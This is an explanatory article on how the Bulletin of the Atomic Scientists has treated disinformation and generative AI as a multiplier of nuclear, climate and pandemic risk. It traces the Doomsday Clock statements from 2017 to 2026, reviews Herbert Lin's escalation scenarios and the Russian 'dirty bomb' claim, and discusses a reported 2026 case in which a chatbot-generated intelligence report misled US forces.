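# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on AI-driven disinformation

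## What is the Bulletin, and what does it claim about disinformation?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is an American nonprofit that publishes a free website and a bimonthly magazine about human-made dangers such as nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents a global catastrophe. Since January 2026 the Clock has stood at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin also argues that false information makes all of these dangers harder to prevent, and that AI is making the problem worse.

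### From atomic newsletter to Doomsday Clock

Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin in Chicago in 1945, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Bulletin's own accounts differ slightly on who the founders were. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), which accompanied the latest Doomsday Clock setting, names Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer alongside the Chicago scientists, while the *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* credits only the Chicago scientists. The Bulletin began as a mimeographed newsletter. According to its *About us* page, the newsletter was meant to urge fellow scientists to help shape policy and to help the public understand what the bombings meant. The founders also expected the atom bomb to be only "the first of many dangerous presents" from modern science.

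The Clock dates from 1947, when the newsletter became a magazine and needed a cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock face with the hands at seven minutes to midnight to suggest a countdown to apocalypse. She chose seven minutes because "it suited my eye," according to the Bulletin's timeline, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor, consulted colleagues and moved the hand for the first time, to three minutes. He decided every move until his death in 1973, after which the Bulletin's board of directors took over. At the end of the Cold War, the board set the Clock to 17 minutes, the furthest from midnight so far, and had to place the hand outside the part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn.

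For sixty years the Clock was about nuclear war. In 2007 the board decided that it should also reflect climate change and new technologies, especially in the life sciences. Kennette Benedict, who had become executive director in 2005, pushed for the change. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (2025), she told John Mecklin, the magazine's longtime editor in chief, that some board members and the Chicago Tribune had thought a wider Clock would dilute the mission. Benedict answered that the Bulletin was returning to its origins, because its early issues had covered all sorts of technologies and their possible harms. Mecklin recalled that board members were still arguing about climate change when he joined in 2011, though less than before.

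Disinformation would have had little place in a clock that measured only nuclear danger. By Mecklin's account, the Bulletin covered nuclear weapons, climate and biosecurity in 2011. The biosecurity coverage grew into "disruptive technologies," a loose category in which he saw room for AI. By 2019 the Bulletin was also filing articles about online falsehoods under that heading.

### Who sets the Clock, and who speaks for the Bulletin

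In 2008 the Bulletin split its board of directors into a Governing Board, which looks after money and communications, and a Science and Security Board, which sets the Clock each year. The Science and Security Board has about 18 experts on nuclear risk, climate and disruptive technologies. It consults the Board of Sponsors, a larger circle of supporters that included eight Nobel laureates in January 2026. The experts meet well before the announcement. For the January 2020 setting, they met in Chicago the previous November, according to the Bulletin's *Annual Report 2019*. The Bulletin publishes the result in a Clock statement, which has a main text of a few pages and longer sections on each kind of risk. Mecklin edited the 2026 statement. He has since retired, and the Bulletin's *What's new at the Bulletin* page lists Sharon Weinberger as his successor.

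Rachel Bronson, a former chief executive, told The Walrus for its article *The Doomsday Clock* that the board does not set the Clock's time by feeding data into computers. Mecklin told Salon in *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026): "Yes, it's a metaphor. No, it's not a scientific calculation." He considers it a judgment by some of the best people in these fields and a way to get tens of millions of people to think about the subject for a day or two.

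The Bulletin publishes three kinds of text, which readers often confuse. A Clock statement is the collective position of the Science and Security Board. Editors and staff writers publish their own articles and introductions. The rest, a large share of the magazine and website, comes from outside authors who speak only for themselves and sometimes contradict each other. In March 2026, for example, the Bulletin ran an essay by Tom Garwin attacking an earlier Bulletin article's portrayal of his father, the physicist Richard Garwin.

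Herbert Lin's writing shows why the distinction is worth keeping. Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy, sat on the Science and Security Board from 2016 to 2025. In a signed article in 2019, he argued that online information warfare is itself an existential threat. A few months later the board, with Lin on it, made the more modest claim that such warfare is a "threat multiplier" for nuclear war and climate change. Lin published another essay on information warfare in March 2026, after he had left the board, and rejoined in June, according to the Bulletin's *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (2026). That essay is therefore his own work, even though he is now a board member again. The separation is not complete, however, because the board also serves as the magazine's editorial advisory board, according to the Bulletin's *Science and Security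 Board* page, so its members have some influence over what the magazine covers.

### The vocabulary

*Misinformation* is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. In 2019 a US radio host promoted a story that China had set off a nuclear weapon in the South China Sea, and a Twitter news account that academics and journalists followed helped it go viral. Matt Field, then an associate editor, debunked the story for the Bulletin. The story was misinformation whether or not the people who spread it believed it.

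*Disinformation* is a narrower term for false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive. The example the Bulletin's magazine covers at most length is Russia's claim in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to explode a "dirty bomb" (ordinary explosives packed with radioactive material). There was no evidence that such a bomb existed. The Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets argues that Moscow was preparing an excuse to use a nuclear weapon, according to a newsletter summary of her article (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

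The *information ecosystem* is the people, media, platforms and institutions through which a society produces, spreads and checks information. In the South China Sea episode, it included the radio host, Twitter, the news account and its followers, and Field. Writers on nuclear risk often speak of "corruption" of this ecosystem. Lin's 2026 essay, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, notes that the term covers provocative content, true statements that mislead, and material that merely distracts, as well as lies.

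*Generative AI* refers to systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Someone who wants to push a false claim can ask a chatbot for two hundred comments that repeat it in different words, and have them in minutes. A *deepfake* is realistic video, audio or imagery made or altered with AI to show an event that did not happen, such as a clip of a president announcing a missile launch that never took place. Generative AI can also put falsehoods into circulation when no one intends to deceive. In an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) promoted in another newsletter, Andrew Gray reports that academic databases have begun to show traces of research that AI tools made up.

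### "A multiplier of existential threat"

The Bulletin devoted much of its March 2026 magazine issue to disinformation. Dan Drollette Jr, a longtime editor there, sets out the central claim in the issue's introduction, *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*. Deception is as old as the Trojan horse, Drollette (2026) writes, but fabricated photos, videos and accounts can now look more real, and one person can produce many of them quickly. AI will probably make this worse, until fakes arrive faster than anyone can check them against evidence. The immediate danger is that false reports could mislead the people who control nuclear weapons during a military crisis. More slowly, as fakes spread, people come to distrust evidence and expertise in general, and a public without a basic shared reality struggles to act on disease or climate change.

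The board holds a similar view but words it more cautiously. Its January 2026 statement says that AI "has the potential" to worsen the existing dysfunction of the information ecosystem, and so to undermine the fact-based public discussion needed to address nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. That year's main text does not use the word "multiplier." Its closest phrase, "threat accelerant," describes the rise of autocratic governments.

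Disinformation threatens the way the Bulletin has tried to reduce risk since 1945, which is to give citizens and officials the facts and hope that they act on them. Mecklin told Salon that if enough people care about a danger, they will push politicians to deal with it, as has happened in the past. This approach stops working if citizens cannot tell which warnings are true, and Mecklin also complained that the media environment is "completely polluted" with disinformation and misinformation.

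Drollette introduces four pieces in the issue:

- Lin's essay sets out three hypothetical scenarios in which AI-made falsehoods contribute to nuclear escalation.
- Sinovets's article reconstructs the "dirty bomb" episode.
- Lisa Fazio, a psychologist, writes about countering health misinformation when the government itself is the source.
- Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami, talks about conspiracy theories in an interview with Dawn Stover, a contributing editor.

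Only the first is mainly about AI. Fazio holds that health misinformation does most harm when powerful people and well-funded campaigns spread it, which has been possible without AI. According to the newsletter item *Why people believe conspiracy theories*, Uscinski's research finds that conspiracy theories are no more common than they used to be. The change he sees is in their acceptance by people at the top of American politics. So the issue is broader than its introduction suggests, and not all of its contributors attribute the problem to technology.

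### What a threat multiplier does

A threat multiplier makes other dangers more likely or harder to manage, whether or not it would be a catastrophe by itself. The Bulletin uses "existential" more loosely than some writers do. Mecklin told Salon that the term covers technologies that could end civilization, even if some people survived.

Invented figures can illustrate the idea of multiplying. Suppose that one danger has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, a second, independent danger has a 0.5% chance, and widespread disinformation multiplies both chances by 1.2.

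| Invented example | Without disinformation | With a multiplier of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First danger, per year | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Second danger, per year | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| At least one of the two, per year | about 1.5% | about 1.8% |
| At least one of the two, over ten years | about 14% | about 16.5% |

The yearly changes are small, but they apply to every danger on the list at once and add up over time. The larger danger also increases more, by 0.2 percentage points rather than 0.1. Because disinformation acts as a multiplier, it would leave the chance of nuclear war at zero if that chance were already zero. Lin's position in 2019 differs from the board's in 2020 on this point. If information warfare is an existential threat in its own right, the table needs a third row for it, with a probability that would remain even if the other two dangers vanished.

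Two changes bring the example closer to the Bulletin's argument. First, a multiplier can increase the damage instead of the odds. False rumors about a vaccine, for example, can make a pandemic deadlier without making a new virus more likely to appear. Second, AI's contribution is separate from that of disinformation as a whole. Suppose traditional disinformation already accounts for the factor of 1.2, and generative AI raises it to 1.3. The two yearly chances become 1.3% and 0.65%, but AI is responsible only for the increase from 1.2 to 1.3. Someone could therefore accept that disinformation is a serious multiplier and still think that AI has hardly changed it.

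The Bulletin appears never to have published figures for how much disinformation raises the risk of nuclear war or anything else. Neither Drollette's introduction nor the main text of the 2026 Clock statement includes an estimate. One can't be inferred from the Clock either, because the board announces a single time for all dangers together, and the seconds are not probabilities. In 2020, for example, the board moved the hand forward by 20 seconds and cited nuclear war, climate change and information warfare, without saying how many of those seconds belonged to each. By calling disinformation a "multiplier," the Bulletin therefore indicates that its board and editors think disinformation increases the other risks, but not by how much.

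## How did disinformation and AI enter the Doomsday Clock statements?

The Bulletin's board has complained about false information in its Clock announcements since 2017, but AI became central to those complaints only in 2024. Between 2016 and 2026, the board moved the Clock six times, from three minutes to 85 seconds before midnight.

| Year | Clock | Wording | Role of information |
|---|---|---|---|
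| 2017 | 2½ minutes (30 seconds closer) | "wanton defiance of scientific truths" | Leaders ignore experts |
| 2018 | 2 minutes (30 seconds closer) | "internet-based deception campaigns" | Threat to elections and public trust |
| 2019 | 2 minutes (no change) | "intentional corruption of the information ecosystem" | Aggravates nuclear and climate dangers |
| 2020 | 100 seconds (20 seconds closer) | "threat multiplier" | Weakens society's ability to respond |
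| 2021 | 100 seconds (no change) | "online lying literally killed" | Multiplier, with COVID-19 as the example |
| 2022 | 100 seconds (no change) | "corrupted information ecosphere" | Aggravates every listed danger |
| 2023 | 90 seconds (10 seconds closer) | "continues unabated" | Minor beside the war in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds (no change) | AI has "great potential to vastly accelerate" corruption | AI may speed up the damage |
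| 2025 | 89 seconds (1 second closer) | "potent threat multiplier" | Aggravates every listed danger |
| 2026 | 85 seconds (4 seconds closer) | AI "has the potential to accelerate" dysfunction | Undermines fact-based public discussion |

### 2017 to 2020: from careless leaders to information warfare

In her introduction to the Bulletin's *A new abnormal* (2019), Rachel Bronson, then chief executive, wrote that the board had moved the Clock in 2017 partly because politicians were approaching nuclear weapons recklessly and partly because they increasingly disregarded expertise, above all on climate change. The board was less worried about new technology. It called the potentially existential threats from emerging technologies "limited at the current time" and asked for someone to monitor them.

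A year later, in *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), the Bulletin's board warned more specifically of hacking and disinformation aimed at elections, and criticized Facebook, Google and established media outlets for being slow to protect people from manipulation. Disinformation could contribute to catastrophe indirectly, because voters help decide policy on nuclear weapons and climate change and are likely to choose badly if they are deceived. But the board put the year's greatest risks "in the nuclear realm." North Korea had just tested what experts judged to be a true thermonuclear device.

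In 2019 the board left the Clock unchanged but gave disinformation much more space in its statement. It accused nationalist leaders of lying shamelessly and then calling the truth "fake news." It answered the objection that governments have always used propaganda by arguing that "a quantitative change of sufficient magnitude qualifies as a qualitative change." On the internet, an anonymous propagandist can reach large foreign populations cheaply and still tailor messages to narrow groups. The point about reach is sound, but the board offered no measure of how many people the extra messages persuaded. The board discussed AI separately, mainly as a worry about weapons that kill without human supervision.

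The Bulletin's *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020) called "cyber-enabled information warfare" a "threat multiplier." The board also described deepfakes as "essentially undetectable as false" and feared that they could cause military chaos, making war through misunderstanding or provocation more likely. It did not connect deepfakes with AI, which it discussed a few paragraphs later as a danger in weapons and military command systems.

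### 2021 to 2023: the pandemic and the war in Ukraine

In the Bulletin's *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021), the board concluded that online lying had killed people during the pandemic, citing false cures, claims that the disease was not serious, and the politicization of face masks. It also blamed false claims of a stolen US election for the riot at the Capitol that January, in which five people died. The board held social media, search engines and mobile devices responsible for exploiting people's readiness to be misled and enraged, but did not attribute any of this to AI.

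The pandemic is probably the best evidence in any of the statements that false information can make a disaster worse. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the board also blamed other things: governments contradicted themselves, and scientists were still learning about the virus while the public wanted answers. The board did not estimate how many deaths falsehoods caused. It suggested that disinformation could have even worse consequences in a nuclear crisis, perhaps leading to a war that ends civilization. COVID-19 is weak support for that claim, because rumors about masks had months to spread among millions of people, whereas a nuclear crisis might last hours and depend on a handful of officials.

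In the Bulletin's *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement*, the board wrote that a "corrupted information ecosphere" had made all the negative trends worse. As in 2019, Lin went further than the board. He said that a world of antagonistic political tribes, each with its own facts, "is itself an existential threat to modern civilization," The Hill reported in *Doomsday clock remains at closest point to midnight*.

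Russia's invasion of Ukraine dominated the 2023 announcement, which also covered disinformation. For once, the news about disinformation was mixed. *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), the Bulletin's press release, counted as good news that American voters had mostly rejected election deniers in 2022 and that Emmanuel Macron had beaten Marine Le Pen in France. The bad news was that online disinformation continued and that the Russian government was keeping truthful reports about the war from its own citizens. The Bulletin also regretted the end of the Disinformation Governance Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security had proposed and then withdrew under political attack. It attributed the opposition to "willful misrepresentation" and did not discuss the more serious worry that a security department might end up judging what is true.

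### 2024 to 2026: AI becomes the accelerant

AI became prominent in the statements in January 2024. In the Bulletin's *AI and other disruptive technologies to watch* (2024), the board called the advance of generative AI the year's most significant development in disruptive technology. It was cautious about the idea that AI might itself destroy humanity, which it called highly contested. The board reasoned that if someone connected a nuclear launch button to ChatGPT, the existential threat would come from the nuclear weapons. AI can do physical harm only through a link to something that acts on the physical world. Disinformation can provide that link, since people who believe a falsehood can act on it.

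The board was more confident about AI's threat to information than about the threat of rogue machines. It thought it "abundantly clear" that AI could greatly speed up the corruption of the information ecosystem, though most of its examples did not involve AI. It cited Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, which it said had "all but abandoned" its measures against impersonation and sharply cut its efforts against conspiracy theories. It also cited a US indictment of 34 Chinese police officers for using thousands of fake accounts to harass dissidents, and a set of Russian websites that impersonated international news organizations. The board expected generative AI to be used in such operations, but did not report that it had been.

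In 2025 the board listed nuclear, climate, biological and technological dangers, then said that disinformation made all of them much worse. The Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025) also said that advances in AI "are making it easier" to spread false information and harder to detect it. The board again blamed people as well as AI, writing that some technology, media and political leaders were helping to spread lies and that the damaged information landscape was in turn producing leaders who discount science.

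The main text of the 2026 statement has one sentence on AI and disinformation. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), one of the longer sections, gives more detail. In it, the board wrote that many platforms were "pulling back on commitments to moderate content" and were reluctant to challenge politicians in power for fear of retaliation. The board added that in the United States, people whom platforms had once banned for spreading disinformation now held political authority and used it to push discredited stories and pursue their enemies.

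In its most striking example, the board wrote that President Donald Trump personally distributed fake information, most recently AI-generated videos announcing the "medbed" as a new kind of health care. Medbeds are the subject of a conspiracy theory, which the board traced to false beliefs about UFOs. The example shows how easily someone can now make a convincing announcement of something that does not exist. But a president already has an enormous audience, and Trump could have promoted medbeds without AI. The board did not say how many people believed the videos or acted on them.

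The board also wrote that Russia and China had both used deepfakes and social media in wide-ranging disinformation campaigns. This claim about AI is more direct than any in the 2024 text, where the Russian and Chinese cases involved fake websites and accounts, but it is less specific because the board named no video, date or target.

Maria Ressa put the case more strongly at the announcement. Ressa, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, had exposed how people used social media to spread disinformation in the Philippines. "We are living through an information Armageddon," she told the online press briefing, as Dunham (2026) reported for Reuters. She blamed technology "from social media to generative AI," said that none of it was anchored in facts, and called chatbots nothing but probabilistic machines. *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (UChicago News,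 2026) also quotes her argument that without facts there can be no truth, and without truth no trust. Her statement that "We cannot solve problems we cannot agree exist," reproduced in *The Doomsday Clock is now set at 85 seconds to midnight* (International Peace Bureau, 2026), is closest to the Bulletin's own reasoning.

Ressa was a guest speaker and did not speak for the board. In 2019 the board had distinguished information warfare, which it described as more insidious, from "a cyber Armageddon" of blackouts and financial meltdown. Its 2026 complaint about chatbots was also milder than hers, mentioning "lingering concerns about their accuracy" and their tendency to make things up.

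### How sure is the board about AI?

The board's language about AI has changed from year to year, and not only by becoming more alarmed. The board wrote in 2024 that AI had "great potential" to make things worse, in 2025 that it was already "making" falsehoods easier to spread, and in 2026 that it again had "the potential" to accelerate the chaos. On a quick reading, the board seems to move from describing a possible harm to describing a present one, and then back.

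The 2026 claim is broader, however. The 2025 sentence is about tools that make false material easier to spread and harder to spot, while the 2026 sentence is about the consequences for public discussion of the major dangers. It is reasonable to be more confident about the first claim than the second. Both kinds of wording appeared on the day of the 2025 setting, when the press release *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025) quoted Lin as saying that AI "has great potential to accelerate the chaos and disorder."

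In the longer sections, the board reused much of its 2024 passage in 2026. It softened some of the wording, changing "abundantly clear" to "clear" and "vastly accelerate" to "accelerate," but strengthened the next sentence. In 2024, AI-enabled corruption of information "may be an important factor" in keeping the world from dealing with its urgent threats. In 2026, AI-enabled distortion "will likely remain an important obstacle." The word "remain" implies that the obstacle already exists, yet the board cited no study or event to show that AI had held up action on any of these threats. These changes may be only editorial. If they reflect a change of mind, the board had become a little less sure how fast AI would do damage and more sure that it had already done some.

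### What the board asked for

The warnings continued, but the proposed remedies became vaguer. In 2018 the board wanted new international protocols to "discourage and penalize" the misuse of information technology, along with measures against all cross-border subversion of democracy. In 2019 it asked governments to begin discussions aimed at norms of behavior, a slower way to pursue the same goal. In 2020 it called for norms against the misuse of science, but asked only for "focused attention" to stop information technology from undermining public trust. In 2021 it proposed no penalties, only that governments, technology firms, academics and responsible media cooperate to find "practical and ethical ways" to combat falsehoods online.

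The 2026 main statement ends with four recommended actions:

- The United States and Russia can resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and all nuclear-armed states can avoid destabilizing missile defenses and keep to the moratorium on explosive tests.
- The international community can prevent the creation of "mirror life" (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and reduce the chance that someone uses AI to create biological threats.
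- The US Congress can support renewable energy and reject Trump's campaign against it.
- The United States, Russia and China can discuss guidelines for AI in their militaries, particularly in nuclear command and control.

Two of the four recommendations concern AI, but none concerns the information ecosystem. The longer section on disruptive technologies calls "appropriate governance of AI and social media platforms" essential, but doesn't say what the rules should be or who should write them. So the main text says that AI could supercharge disinformation but doesn't recommend any response.

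The board did not explain the omission. One possible reason is that it was now blaming different parties. In 2018 it was writing about foreign interference and companies that were slow to respond, and it could ask governments to act against both. By 2026 it was accusing the U.S. president, Russia and China, whose cooperation any international agreement would need.

The proposals in the 2018 and 2019 statements would have penalized the use of information technology to undermine public trust in political institutions. An autocrat could easily turn such a norm against critics and reporters, since accurate reporting on corruption also undermines trust. The board did not say who would decide what counted as misuse.

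### Has disinformation ever moved the Clock?

Disinformation has never moved the Doomsday Clock alone. The strongest case is 2020, when the headline of the Bulletin's press release, *IT IS NOW 100 SECONDS TO MIDNIGHT* (2020), listed the rise of "Cyber-Enabled Disinformation Campaigns" as a reason for the move, alongside nuclear weapons and climate change. The board's explanation in the statement itself was somewhat different. It said it moved the hand because leaders were dismantling the treaties and institutions that had kept these dangers under control, and it cited a corrupted media environment as one reason governments had failed to respond. Disinformation was therefore an indirect contributing cause, and the headline made it look more prominent than it was.

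In 2021 the board came closest to describing disinformation as a factor in setting the Clock. It wrote that events in the nuclear, climate and disinformation arenas "might justify moving the clock closer to midnight," but the election of a US president who accepted climate science and favored cooperation weighed against them, and the Clock did not move. In 2023 the board reported some good news about disinformation but still moved the Clock forward ten seconds, "largely (though not exclusively)" because of the war in Ukraine, as it wrote in the Bulletin's *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023). In 2026 it blamed a "failure of leadership" across many dangers. The Clock's moves do not follow the strength of the board's language about information. The board left the Clock unchanged in 2019, when its statement had some of the most dramatic passages on the subject.

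The board does not publish how much weight it gives each danger, so outsiders cannot check how it sets the clock. Nor does it publish how many members dissent. In 2019, Bronson thanked Mecklin for blending different viewpoints into a unified statement, "no easy feat," which suggests disagreements that readers never see. A one-second move, like the one in 2025, also looks far more precise than any judgment about the state of the world could be.

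The Bulletin accepts that the setting is a judgment, and used that word for the 2022 time, according to Common Dreams (2022). The board starts from comparisons that people can make without a formula, such as whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than a year earlier, Live Science (2022) reported. In 2020 the board acknowledged that it was strange to place the world closer to doomsday than during the Cold War, when there were tens of thousands more nuclear weapons, and called this "a profound assertion that demands serious explanation." It explained that the technological threats were at least as dangerous as in the two previous years and that the means of managing them were breaking down. When the board moved the clock by one second in 2025, it said that any move so close to midnight should count as a sign of extreme danger.

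The Bulletin's other answer, which Mecklin gave Salon, is that the Clock exists to make people think about these dangers. Daniel Holz, the board's chair, spoke in 2025 of starting "a global conversation," according to Dombovari, and UChicago News (2022) reported that the Bulletin wants to spur people to action rather than frighten them. This is a fair defense of a symbol, and by that standard it is enough for the announcement to get people talking about disinformation.

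## How could false information make nuclear war and other dangers more likely?

The Bulletin's statements and articles add up to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Preventing nuclear war, climate disasters and pandemics takes decisions based on shared facts.
2. Disinformation erodes those facts, or people's trust in them.
3. AI makes disinformation cheaper, more plentiful and more convincing.
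4. AI-driven disinformation therefore makes each of these dangers greater.

The Bulletin has sometimes put the first premise too strongly. When the Clock stood at two minutes to midnight, the technology magazine CIO reported the Bulletin's view that only evidence-based research and rational debate could prevent such a catastrophe. But in October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers spent days deciding what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba before the public knew the missiles were there. They needed accurate intelligence but not an informed public debate. A small group could not handle climate change that way, because addressing it takes laws and spending that voters have to accept for decades.

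Disinformation could therefore do harm in the two ways Drollette describes. It could work slowly, through public debate, or quickly, if leaders act on a false report in a crisis. Evidence for one is little help in judging the other, so the pandemic is a poor guide to a nuclear crisis.

The Bulletin's argument also depends on AI's harms outweighing its benefits in countering disinformation. Analysts can use AI to find fakes, and people who have learned to distrust video are harder to fool with a fake one.

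### Is information warfare a catastrophe in itself?

In "The existential threat from cyber-enabled information warfare," Lin (2019) called information warfare "an existential threat in its own right" and a multiplier of nuclear and climate dangers. He described the catastrophe as a "global information dystopia," in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic self-government and anti-Enlightenment values undermine civilization everywhere. GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb* called this "a startling claim."

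These two roles are hard to separate. If a society can no longer tell what is true, fails to stop a nuclear war, and perishes, then the war destroyed it and information warfare was again a multiplier. Lin's stronger claim requires the dystopia to be a catastrophe even if no war, plague or climate disaster follows. The permanent loss of self-government worldwide might qualify. But governments in the Soviet bloc lied to their people systematically for decades, and several of those countries later gained a free press. A defender of Lin could answer that those countries had an outside world to learn from, and that a global dystopia would leave none. That difference matters, but every major society would then have to fail together, even though rival governments usually spread conflicting falsehoods and have reasons to expose each other's.

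Two years later, Lin made a narrower claim to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. He described information warfare as an existential threat to American society and democracy, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021). This claim is easier to defend, since a country can lose its democracy without civilization ending, but it also concerns a different kind of danger from the ones the Clock was built to measure.

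### From a fake to a nuclear decision

In a March 2026 essay, Lin argues that AI raises the risk of nuclear escalation in four connected ways: it amplifies disinformation, overloads analysts, shortens the time for decisions, and exploits weaknesses in people and institutions.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, amplify this danger. For anyone who wants to corrupt the information environment, "there may be no better tool," Lin writes in his essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The models produce enormous volumes of new text and, increasingly, images and video. They also take less skill to use than older methods, so more people can try. Lin adds that a propagandist can tailor the output to the weaknesses of nuclear command and warning systems. The Genetic Literacy Project reprinted this passage in *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*.

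Analysts facing a flood of plausible false leads have to treat each one as possibly meaningful. Suppose a team receives 40 leads a day, 10 of them important, and has time to check 50, so it checks them all. Then an adversary adds 460 fakes a day. If the team can't tell them apart and picks at random, it checks one lead in ten and finds, on average, one of the 10 important ones. If software removes 90% of the fakes first, 86 leads remain and the team finds nearly six. The damage depends heavily on how well the software filters out fakes, and on whether analysts can give priority to sources they already trust.

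Leaders may not have time to check whether information is true. Peter W. Singer writes in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that nuclear command systems have traditionally given leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and respond, and that maneuvering hypersonic weapons could cut this to under ten minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that leaders may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning of an attack, but in other cases could deliberate for days or weeks. A viral video could matter more in the days before a warning, when it could shape what officials expect an ambiguous radar signal to mean, than in the last ten minutes, when a president is unlikely to be looking at it.

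The weaknesses in Lin's fourth step include habits of mind that make people think less clearly under pressure. One, according to Singer, is that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers raised many of their most dangerous options in the first frantic days and later dropped them. In *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas imagine the same crisis in the age of social media and suggest that Kennedy might not have had that time to reconsider. He would also have lost that time if independent investigators had found the missiles and published accurate pictures, so false information need not be the cause.

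Lin applies his argument to three hypothetical crises. A newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists them as a crisis involving Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. According to Drollette, AI in these scenarios distorts each side's perceptions, contaminates intelligence, and confuses the signals that nuclear states send about their intentions.

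A simplified example, not taken from Lin, shows how the steps could connect in a crisis like the NATO one. During a large exercise near the Russian border, someone posts AI-made videos of trucks carrying nuclear warheads, along with a faked recording of a general who says the exercise is cover for an attack. Hundreds of invented eyewitnesses back up the story. Russian analysts can't dismiss it all, because the exercise involves real convoys and real generals. While they are checking, a commander moves missile launchers out of their bases as a precaution. American satellites detect the launchers, and NATO raises its alert level. In Moscow, the higher alert looks like proof that the recording was genuine. From then on, the crisis can continue without more fakes, because each side is responding to the other's real actions.

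A plausible story like this can still be very unlikely. It takes about five steps: the fakes occupy the analysts, the launchers move, NATO raises its alert, Moscow misreads the alert, and someone uses a nuclear weapon. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 3%, and 50% is too high for the last step. Lin could reply that many other sequences also lead to war, so their chances add up, and that nobody should wait for statistics on nuclear wars.

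The reply is a good reason to use scenarios to look for weak points in command systems, but it doesn't support Lin's more factual claim that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence." Lin would need real cases to support that claim. The Stanley Center, a policy organization that worked on the same problem before the current wave of AI, acknowledged in *Three Tweets to Midnight* that there were "still many unknowns" about how social media affects international conflict.

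### Would leaders fall for it?

The most serious objection to the fast route is probably that presidents can learn about missile launches from satellites, radar, spies and direct lines to other governments, so they don't have to rely on social media. Their analysts can compare a viral video with what those sources show.

Singer writes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online. Sharing a fake image is a much smaller step than ordering a strike. Singer thinks AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, but does not expect any government to let AI decide on a nuclear launch.

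Fakes can also do damage when nobody believes them. Defense One (2026) reported that Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, warned in August 2026 that AI fakes were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He said this would make it harder for the country to unite against an attack. Bradley's staff had played pranks with AI that an outsider probably could not have recognized. A leader who doubts every recording is safer from forgeries, but may also doubt a genuine warning, or a genuine reassurance from the other side.

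The best evidence that classified systems offer incomplete protection comes from an accident. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. It was false, and an analyst had used AI to produce it, as Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN. Torres (2026), in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, retold the details of their investigation:

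- An analyst at the Pacific special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest.
- The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a wrong conclusion.
- The analyst used AI again to put the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out without checking it.
- Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials reread the report and found the mistake.

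The chatbot made this error despite having classified data, which was part of the material it misread. The standard format probably made the result look more trustworthy. One of CNN's sources said the report "nearly sparked a war." Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, went further and wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction. But both governments would have had many chances to stop between boarding a ship and a nuclear attack. Officials also caught the mistake when they reread the report, though very late, which supports the objection.

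Nobody set out to deceive the Americans, so the episode was misinformation, not disinformation. It supports a broader worry than the one in Lin's March essay. Two weeks after the CNN story, Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argued that current AI could trigger a war without malicious intent, by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and swamping decision-makers with information. Lin had raised a related problem in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a talk for Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with disarmament. Many governments promise to keep a "human in the loop" for nuclear decisions. Lin asked what the promise is worth if the president gets all information from screens driven by GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, since the model would then select the facts behind the president's decision.

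### The "dirty bomb" claim of October 2022

Drollette cites Russia's "dirty bomb" allegation as evidence that Lin's scenarios are less far-fetched than they may seem. In the article he introduces, Polina Sinovets argues that the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis. Russia was trying, at first badly, to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from the Kherson region across the Dnipro River. By her account, Vladimir Putin wanted an excuse for a nuclear strike, but he also wanted to frighten Ukraine and its allies out of destroying the retreating army.

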